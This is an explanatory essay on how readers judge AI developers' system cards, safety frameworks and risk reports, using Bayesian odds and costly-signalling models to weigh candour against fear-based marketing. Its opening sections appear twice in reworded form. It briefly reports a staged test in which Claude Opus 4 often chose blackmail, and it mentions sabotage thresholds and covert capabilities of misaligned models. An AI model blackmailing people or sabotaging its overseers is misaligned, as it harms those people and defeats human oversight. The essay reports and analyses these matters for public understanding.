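# How outside observers update their beliefs about AI developers from published safety evaluations

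## What AI developers publish about safety and who reads it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them, and they publish many of the results. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests. In November 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the firms that build the models. The fullest account of a model's dangers therefore usually comes from the company that hopes to sell it. Readers have to judge both how dangerous the model is and how far to believe the company.

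### The documents

A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is the report of safety tests and results that a developer publishes with a model. The central tests are *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which check whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most cards cover much more than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two levels of safeguards, covers seven areas, some on misuse and others on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and ordinary skills such as coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions), health, hallucinations and deception of users.

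A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a new one;
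- enough trust, access and capacity for subterfuge that a model could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences;
- the automation of research in key fields, beginning with AI research itself.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, grades capabilities as "High" or "Critical". A company writes its framework before it has the test results, so readers can compare the later system card with it.

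The periodic *risk report* is newer and covers all of a company's models together. Anthropic commits in its policy to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must describe how models could cause catastrophe, the evidence on what the models can and tend to do, the protections in place, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and review what has changed since the last report. Its experts write the draft, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company may redact passages for legal, commercial, privacy or public-safety reasons, but must disclose that each redaction exists.

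The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as an argument, with eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations and an overall assessment. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The layout lets a sceptic reject one claim and see how much of the conclusion depended on it.

### From two pages to two hundred

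The safety reports that AI developers publish descend from the model card, a record of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that a card accompany every released machine-learning model. The paper was concerned with errors that affect some groups of people more than others, rather than with catastrophic risks. Its leading example was commercial face recognition that had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. The card would state what the model was for, what it was not for, and how well it performed for different groups, with the data and measures behind each figure. The paper included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. The card would also name the developer, partly so that readers could infer possible conflicts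 of interest.

Model cards had become common by 2024, when *What's documented in AI?* drew on some 32,000 of them and even the US Census Bureau had a tool for generating them. By spring 2025, the leading AI companies were using the form for a different purpose, to present tests of whether a model could assist an attack with biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with their main models that spring. In their view, publishing such reports builds public trust by giving evidence for safety claims and lets third parties examine the methods.

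## What AI developers publish about safety and who reads it

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them, and publish many of the results. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a November 2026 article in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the firms that build the models. The fullest account of a model's dangers therefore usually comes from the company that hopes to sell it. Readers have to judge both how dangerous the model is and how far to believe the company.

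### The documents

A *system card*, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving its safety tests and their results. The central tests are *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which check whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most cards also cover many other topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two levels of safeguards, covers seven areas spanning misuse, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and ordinary skills such as coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions), health, hallucinations and deception of users.

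A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapon;
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a new one;
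- enough trust, access and capacity for subterfuge that a model could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences;
- the automation of research in key fields, beginning with AI research itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for "High" and "Critical" capabilities. Because a company sets its thresholds before it has a new model's results, readers can check the model's later system card against them.

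The periodic *risk report* is newer and covers a company's models together. Anthropic commits in its policy to publishing one every three to six months. Each report must describe how the models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities and tendencies, the protections in place, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and review what has changed since the last report. Its experts write the draft, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the result. The company may redact passages for legal, commercial, privacy or public-safety reasons, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

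Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its chapter on misaligned models as an argument. The chapter sets out eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then lists limitations and gives an overall assessment. This layout lets a sceptic reject one claim and see how much of the conclusion depended on it.

### From two pages to two hundred

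These documents descend from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released machine-learning model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues worried about errors that fall on some groups of people more than others. One of their examples was commercial face recognition that had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. The card would state what the model was for, what it was not for, and how well it performed for different groups. It would also name the developer, partly so that readers could infer possible conflicts of interest. The paper included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments.

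Model cards became common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) drew on some 32,000 of them, and by then even the US Census Bureau had a tool for generating them. The leading AI companies, meanwhile, adapted the form to report safety tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with their main models in spring 2025. All the reports included tests relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Reed et al. believe that publishing such reports builds public trust by giving evidence for safety claims, and that it lets third parties examine the methods.

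Safety documents have grown longer as they have covered more. Anthropic's first periodic risk report, which followed its *2025 pilot risk report*, came out in February 2026 and ran to about a hundred pages. The August edition had 186, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 210 pages long, and Anthropic published another, for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later. Google divides its reporting between two documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads most of these documents closely and writes as "thezvi", noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's new model came with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. Few people will read all of that, which leaves room for intermediaries. One of them, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, turns the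 cards into trading cards so that visitors can compare what the companies disclose and find the gaps.

### How a test result becomes a claim of safety

Companies use a chain of judgements to decide whether a model is safe to release, because no test gives that verdict. The September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 lets readers follow one such chain from start to finish.

To assess its threshold for known biological weapons, for example, Anthropic set a score for each automated test above which it would consider the result notable. On two long virology tasks that score was 0.80, and the model got 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images it got 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Another test asked for DNA fragments that would get past the screening used by gene-synthesis firms. The model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, which was below even the lower level of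 concern, and Anthropic doubts that the test measures anything biologically real. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model may have crossed the threshold, and chose to proceed as though it had.

So the case for release has to rest on the protections rather than the scores. These protections are filters that check exchanges in real time, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk to be "low, but still not negligible".

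To assess the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic had specialists try to plan attacks with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody rated the model level with a world-leading expert. Reviewers saw few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it applied extra biological safeguards anyway.

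The first of these arguments fails if the filters let through what they should block. The second fails if the testers did not draw out everything the model can do, which is why Anthropic ran much of this work on a version without the usual training to refuse. Reed and colleagues applied a checklist called STREAM that follows the same path from score to conclusion. It covers, among other things, which results would rule a capability in or out, how testers prompted the model, how uncertain the scores are, how humans do on the same test, and how the evidence connects with the overall verdict. Published reports answer only some of these questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Better test design will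 not settle the last point, because it concerns the company rather than the test.

### Who reads them, and to decide what

Mitchell and colleagues had a wide audience in mind, from software developers choosing a model to people affected by its decisions. The audience in 2026 is wider, and different readers look for different information in the same documents.

Researchers have to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and a few of them see more than the public does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is based on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the reviewers state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. *What is Safety?*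 (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) instead examines how the wording of 75 safety documents from three companies establishes the companies' authority to define safety.

Journalists have to find news in a safety report, and most coverage of the August report led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* led with an eleven-month gap in protection, and SiliconANGLE led with an unreleased model stronger than any Anthropic had described before. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger read the same report to see what had changed since February.

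Regulators have to judge whether a company has assessed its risks properly and whether to demand more, and some can now cite laws that require companies to publish. Rival firms use the reports to compare models and to judge how cautious they can be while staying competitive. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on whether it can be confident that competitors are taking similar precautions, and published evidence is one of the few ways to find out. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, thinks that Anthropic's publication of its first framework probably prompted other developers to write theirs.

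Readers also include people who use or pay for the models. Chan mentions parents deciding whether a model is fit for their children, government clients who want evidence of neutrality, and firms that build products on top of someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues add insurers and investors. An insurer needs to be considerably more certain before writing a policy than a parent does before choosing a model, because the parent can switch models more easily than the insurer can get out of the policy.

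### A belief about the model and a belief about the developer

All these readers can learn from a report what the model can do, how often it misbehaves and whether its safeguards hold. They can also learn about the developer, and it helps to distinguish its competence, motives and candour. *Candour* means reporting what was found whether or not it helps the developer. Chan draws a related distinction between behavioural evidence, about what models do, and process evidence, about what developers do. He argues that if a company announces one procedure and follows another without a good reason, the mismatch may indicate a lack of effort, regardless of the model's scores.

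Readers can update their beliefs about a model's risks separately from their beliefs about its developer's openness. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he had expected this, so the news hardly changed his view of the model. He still gave OpenAI credit for admitting the result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that some of the contents of Anthropic's August risk report alarmed him. His opinion of the company still improved moderately, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. He added that this applied only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

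The same disclosure can make observers think less of a developer's competence and more of its candour. Anthropic, for example, failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its filters and then published it.

### Updating on a report: Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for combining a report with what a reader already thought. The *prior* is the probability an observer gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

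posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that a model is safe enough to release, the evidence is a reassuring report, and a safe model would get such a report with probability 0.95. An observer can conclude very little from that figure alone, because the ratio also depends on how often an unsafe model would get such a report.

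If weak tests would pass a safe model 95% of the time and an unsafe model 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. A reader who began at even odds that the model is safe ends at 1.6 to 1, a probability of 61%. If the tests would pass an unsafe model only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and the same reader ends at about 90%.

| Prior that the model is safe | After a pass on weak tests | After a pass on strict tests |
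|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 70% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

A failed safety test can be good grounds for alarm even if the test is too weak for a pass to reassure anyone. If a safe model fails 5% of the time and an unsafe one fails 40% of the time, a failure is eight times as likely when the model is unsafe. For an observer who starts with a 50% probability that the model is safe, a failure lowers that probability to 11%.

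The difference between 61% and 90% comes entirely from the reader's opinion of the testing, and so from their opinion of the developer's competence. A reader who thinks the tests are equally likely to be weak or strict should estimate that an unsafe model passes 35% of the time, which puts that reader at 73%. The pass should also raise their probability that the tests are weak from 50% to 60%, because models are more likely to pass weak tests.

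The figures so far assume that the company publishes whatever it finds. Suppose instead that the tests are strict, but half the time the company would hide a failure and publish a reassuring report anyway. An unsafe model would then get a reassuring report 55% of the time, and a safe one 97.5% of the time. The ratio drops from 9.5 to about 1.8, and a reader who would have been 90% confident that the model is safe is only 64% confident, hardly better off than with the weak tests.

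## Whether alarming findings show candour or salesmanship

A reassuring report loses most of its value as evidence once readers suspect the company would have hidden a failure. An alarming report does not raise that suspicion, because the company chose to publish the bad news. But readers cannot tell from the report alone whether bad news hurts the company that publishes it, and they disagree sharply about this. Some take alarming findings as a sign of good faith, while others think fear helps AI companies sell their models and get rules passed that burden their rivals.

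### Bad news as a sign of good faith

Readers who trust alarming safety reports reason that developers seldom invent findings that damage themselves. American courts sometimes use similar reasoning to admit second-hand evidence of a statement that damaged the person who made it. Economists would call an alarming report a *costly signal*, an act that shows something about the sender because a different kind of sender would lose too much by doing it.

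The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief whose co-authors included Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board. CSET counts as costly any statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs out. It describes four ways of paying:

- *tying hands*, or making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models;
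- *sunk costs*, which the sender pays at the outset, such as investment in test facilities;
- *instalment costs*, which the sender pays later, such as continued verification of a system;
- *reducible costs*, which the sender pays up front but can offset over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

CSET compares two companies' attempts to show that they took safety seriously. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. The card did less to persuade anyone of OpenAI's general commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had led rivals to speed up or bypass their safety reviews, and Google had created a "green lane" for quick releases. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. CSET classes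 this delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up potential revenue and was not trying to recoup it through a larger market share.

On this account, a company's sacrifices are better evidence than its writing, but they are harder to inspect. Anyone can read a system card, but only Anthropic knew how close Claude was to being a product when the company held it back, and the size of the sacrifice depends on that. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about these sacrifices differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional. For example, OpenAI meant ChatGPT's release as a low-key research preview, but people learned more about the company's priorities from it than from the system card.

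Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a statement of good intentions is evidence of them only if companies that make such statements reliably behave better than companies that don't. A signal is therefore more informative if it is hard to fake and if a company can't send it without changing much of what it does. A pledge to be careful is easy to fake and requires little change. A detailed account of what went wrong in testing is somewhat better evidence, if only because someone has to run the tests first.

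Others have judged the developers candid by assessing the people who run them. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on "many years of experience in weighing corporate BS" to conclude that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, "aren't faking it". He sees a real disagreement about the technology. Clark thinks that AI may learn to improve itself and that developers are growing powerful systems they do not fully understand, while critics in the White House see steady progress in a competitive market. Outsiders cannot check a journalist's sense of who is sincere, but it is a kind of evidence that no system card contains.

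There is also evidence that alarming findings hurt the developer that publishes them. When Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had often chosen blackmail in a staged test, it faced a backlash on social media (Fortune, 2025), and some people said the results would make users distrust the model. A developer that keeps raising false alarms also risks being ignored when it has a true one. For this reason the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, thinks leading developers are among the few who can credibly announce a near-disaster. They can see how people use their models, and as members of the industry they have some incentive not to raise false alarms.

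The fear also came from outside the companies. In May 2023, more than a hundred professors of AI joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Critics almost immediately raised concerns about public relations and self-serving regulation, but those motives explain the executives' signatures much better than the professors'.

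### Fear as a way to sell models and burden rivals

In October 2025, Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Axios' *New AI battle* reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means companies bending regulation to serve themselves. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging start-ups.

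State laws were a large part of the quarrel. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on them. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California. Sacks argues that Anthropic's publicity about the dangers frightens legislators into passing strict laws of this kind, which Anthropic can afford to comply with but start-ups and open-source developers cannot. He was still making the argument in August 2026, after he had left the job. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Sacks's warning that a federal AI agency would resemble the offices that license American drivers, with models waiting in long queues for approval. Sacks thinks advanced AI is too powerful to centralise, and says Amodei considers it too powerful to distribute.

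By April 2026, critics were accusing Anthropic of using fear to increase sales as well as to influence regulation. Anthropic had just restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, to selected companies. On 10 April, the podcast All-In, which Sacks co-hosts, ran a segment on the decision titled "serious or marketing stunt?" That month, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing".

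Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, made the commercial argument at length in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (April 2026). "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch," she wrote. Altman had spoken of existential risk in 2023 while ChatGPT was coming to dominate the market. By 2026, the executives were warning of lost jobs and cyberattacks instead, and some seemed to be competing to give the most frightening forecast. They had also begun to propose remedies. Anthropic accompanied its warnings about Mythos with a programme in which technology firms would secure their software before the model's release, and OpenAI followed its warnings about jobs with a 13-page plan for industrial policy. Olson pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. She admitted, though, that nobody without access to Mythos could easily tell how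 exaggerated the warnings about it were.

Olson's precedent is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI said in 2019 it would keep from general release because it was too dangerous. OpenAI later released it anyway, and by her account nothing happened except that people became more curious about the company. Amodei and Clark worked there at the time, so the episode is relevant to Anthropic too.

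The harmless outcome shows that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was wrong, but OpenAI may still have believed it. Suppose that an honest but cautious developer raises a false alarm over 40% of its unfamiliar models, and a developer that uses fear as advertising does so over 80%. A reader who initially thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind should, after one false alarm, raise the probability that it is advertising from 50% to 67%. That is a substantial change, but well short of proof. The result also depends heavily on the 40% estimate. Someone who thinks that developers knew very little in 2019 about what language models could do would make that estimate higher, and would learn even less from the false alarm.

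Olson also cites research on *two-sided messages*, which mention points against the speaker's own case. Studies going back to the 1940s, she writes, show that acknowledging weaknesses can make an argument more persuasive because the speaker seems truthful, especially to educated or sceptical audiences like the people who read system cards. If the research applies, a company can benefit from admitting faults whether or not it is honest, so the admission proves neither honesty nor dishonesty. Persuasive speakers also usually concede a small point to win a larger one. Admitting that a model could help someone build a weapon is a large concession, and fits that pattern only if the larger point is how powerful the model is.

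A more moderate version of the charge grants that the companies mean what they say. Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European branch, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, November 2026) that many of these views about safety are "very genuinely held". He worries that governments will let the companies form "a safety cartel". The leading American developers have spent enormous sums and, in his opinion, have little to protect them from cheaper competition, much of it from Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that such models were about four months behind the best closed American ones. By then OpenAI and Anthropic, though bitter rivals, had both been warning American policymakers about these models.

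Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of calls to slow AI development "very suspicious". The Next Web lists other suggestive dates: Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Mythos was too powerful to release, its confidential filing for a share sale on 1 June, and its call for a coordinated slowdown four days later. Such coincidences deserve little weight, because Anthropic announces models, funding or policy so often that almost any warning would fall close to something it stood to profit from.

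### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's defenders responded quickly in October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company and that Amodei rebutted Sacks's claims. Amodei replied more fully in August 2026, in a long post on X that Kahn describes. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the regulations Anthropic had favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models.

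The exemptions are a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a law that exempts small companies is a poor way to crush them, and anyone can check the text of a bill. They are a weaker answer to von Thun, because the competitors that threaten Anthropic's prices are large developers with models close to its own, and a threshold that spares start-ups may well cover those developers. Amodei replied to this point more generally, saying he wanted "rules of the road" that would leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. How much room the rules would leave depends on how strictly legislators wrote them.

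Kahn also argues, in Amodei's defence, that a regulation can favour big companies somewhat and still be worth having. Restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules. This argument helps Anthropic's policies more than its reputation, because a company could support a good law for selfish reasons.

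Amodei was replying to Gavin Baker, an investor who had appeared on All-In. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim. Baker also complained that Amodei's gloomy statements were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that warnings were not the main cause. He thought the public had lost trust in the industry and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" would not win it back. AI companies would have to deliver benefits such as cures for cancer, and he said the most accurate criticism of them was that they had not yet done so.

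Baker thinks alarm hurts AI companies, while Sacks thinks it is a strategy for getting ahead. Both could be right if Anthropic gets the benefits of alarm but shares the damage with the rest of the industry. If Anthropic bears most of the damage itself, then the alarm Baker complains about is a statement against Anthropic's own interest.

### What publication has to cost

A simple model shows why the cost of publishing matters so much. In the model, developers are either careful or careless, and they know which they are, but outsiders do not. Each developer can publish a full account of its tests or stay silent. Being thought careful is worth 10 to either kind, in units that combine trust, contracts and lighter scrutiny. Publishing costs the careful developer 4, because it has only a few problems to admit and fix. It costs the careless developer 15, because its tests find worse problems and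 its customers will want them all fixed.

The careful developer publishes and comes out 6 ahead. The careless one would end up 5 behind, so it stays silent. A reader who sees a full report can therefore be certain that a careful developer wrote it, even if that reader started out very suspicious. The general condition is

cost to the careful developer < gain from being believed < cost to the careless developer

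If being believed were worth only 3, neither careful nor careless companies would publish. If publishing required a sacrifice of 4 from both, both would publish, and readers would learn nothing from the sacrifice. So a sacrifice is informative only when it is harder for a careless company to make. Anthropic's delay of Claude probably meets this test if careless companies care more about early revenue, but the lost revenue alone does not establish that it does.

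If an alarming report brings 12 in publicity to whichever company publishes it, the careful developer's cost of 4 becomes a profit of 8, even before any gain from being believed. The careless developer's cost drops from 15 to 3, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed. Both kinds of developer therefore publish, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader who began at 50% stays at 50%.

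Readers are less impressed when careless developers publish too, so publishing is less rewarding. Suppose the gain from being believed is proportional to readers' confidence, and readers take silence as a sign of carelessness. At 50% confidence, being believed is worth 5 instead of 10. A careless developer still comes out 2 ahead by publishing (5 + 12 − 15). If publicity were worth 8 instead of 12, it would lose 2, and some careless developers would stop publishing. Readers' confidence in the remaining publishers would then rise until careless developers who published just broke even.

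| Publicity from an alarming report | Share of careless developers that publish | Reader's confidence that a publisher is careful (starting at 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 5 | none | 100% |
| 8 | 43% | 70% |
| 10 | all | 50% |
| 12 | all | 50% |

Both camps tend to claim more than they need to. Critics can make their case without showing that publicity offsets everything a careless developer loses by publishing. In this example that loss is 15, but the signal is already worthless once publicity reaches 10. Defenders can concede that alarming findings bring some publicity, because the first 5 units do no harm to the signal. The dispute is over how much publicity such findings bring, which nobody has measured so far.

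### How to tell whether alarm pays

Alarming findings about a developer's own mistakes are better evidence of candour than alarming findings about its models' capabilities. News that a model can find unknown flaws in operating systems is also an advertisement, because it shows customers how capable the model is. Anthropic gets no such benefit from the news that it left some of its filters off for eleven months. A company interested only in publicity would publish a lot about its models' powers and very little about its own errors. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained plenty about both.

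Sales figures are limited evidence of whether alarming findings work as salesmanship. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026, up from $47 billion in May and more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Months of frightening announcements did not ruin the business, but demand for coding tools drove part of the growth, and no one knows what Anthropic would have earned without them.

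Amodei has argued that safety and sales go together. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. This weakens the view that Anthropic's safety work goes against its interests, because if customers pay for safety, a company gains by looking careful. But the same customers should dislike hearing that a model blackmails people or evades its instructions, so Amodei's argument gives no reason to think that such findings increase sales.

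Withholding a model seems a clearer sacrifice than publishing a report about it, but only if the company could have served the customers it turned away. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) describes sceptics who suspected that Anthropic limited Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Anthropic said it did so purely for safety reasons. Anthropic has records of its spare capacity in April 2026 that would do much to settle the question.

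Publishing alarming findings might also lose a company the government's goodwill. In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. According to Politico's account, relayed by the Greek news site Newsbeast in *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could hurt its image and its treatment by the authorities. The possible consequences it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa decisions affecting staff. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but it did so after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its tools, so the label is weak evidence of how the government would respond to a published test result.

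The S-1 is also relevant because companies write these documents to attract investors. If alarm helps a company sell itself, it should appeal to investors too. Anthropic's filing, however, presents safety incidents as a threat to its business, through damage to its reputation, public backlash and new regulation. The filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But companies routinely list a great many risks before a share sale, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

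Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was struck by how little alarm the filing contained compared with Anthropic's other writing. He thought that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as ordinary engineering, and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A company that believed fear attracted money would be unlikely to tone it down for investors. The filing is therefore evidence that alarm puts investors off, though weak evidence, because lawyers have a large say in such documents.

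Altman's accusation is some evidence on the other side. If he had thought fear was driving customers away from Anthropic, he would have had little reason to complain. But he might have hoped that calling it "fear-based marketing" would drive them away.

Better evidence may become available once Anthropic's shares are trading. Researchers could study how the price moves on days when the company publishes bad news, separating reports of dangerous abilities from reports of mistakes. If the price regularly rose after admissions of error, Sacks and Olson would have a strong case. A fall would be harder to interpret, because investors would be reacting to both the mistake and the decision to publish it. Internal forecasts from before publication would be the most direct evidence, because a report's value as evidence of a company's character depends on how much harm the company expected from publishing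 it, and executives can guess wrong.

### When sincere belief is also profitable

Many of the critics think the companies can be both sincere and self-interested. Loke says of the companies' calls for slower development that "they have some safety concerns, they have some commercial anxiety". The AI-safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes as a dissenting voice, agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but thinks this makes matters worse. In his view, Anthropic makes it respectable for everybody to build the technology by presenting safety as a problem it can solve, and so benefits from its employees' concern.

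The arithmetic is a reason to keep the two questions apart. When publicity led both kinds of developer to publish, the reader's estimate returned to its starting point of 50% rather than falling to zero. Evidence that alarm is profitable removes a reason to trust Anthropic but gives no reason to distrust it, because a sincere company would also issue warnings that happened to be profitable. To show insincerity, critics would need evidence of something that sincere companies seldom do, such as warning the public of a danger that their own staff privately dismissed.

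If warnings are profitable, an industry can fill with sincere alarmists. Rosenstock points out that signals can spread through selection as well as strategy, since companies that do well persist and others copy them. Suppose two equally sincere founders, one anxious and one relaxed, start companies of the same size, and the anxious founder's warnings attract enough talent and money for that company to grow 50% a year relative to the other. After four years it would be about five times as large. Outsiders would see that the biggest company gave the loudest warnings and profited from them, even though neither founder had said anything for effect.

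A company can be sincere without being candid. If it sincerely fears AI, it may publish its most worrying results and leave out duller ones because it wants the public to share its fear. Leicht thinks Anthropic acts in good faith, but he sees a problem in its doing both research and lobbying. Anthropic wants certain laws, and the main obstacle is that its opponents do not share its view of the evidence, so they discount whatever evidence it produces. This gives Anthropic a reason to release something more alarming. If readers discount every warning by a third, a company that wants them to believe in a 10% risk has to announce 15%, and once readers notice this, they will discount its warnings further.

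Leicht advises Anthropic to do less politics to protect its standing as a source of information. He expects this to be slow work with little reward over the next few years, because at present "no one believes you anyways".

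## The case for judging the evidence and setting motives aside

Leicht's complaint is about who gets believed. Some technical readers avoid that dispute by ignoring why a developer published a report and asking only whether the results support the conclusion, since a developer's sincerity doesn't determine whether its tests are good.

Outsiders can check whether a set of scores supports the claim attached to it, but they cannot observe motives. Criticising a test also gives the developer something specific to fix, which an accusation of bad faith does not. People who disagree about Anthropic's character can still agree that a sample was too small.

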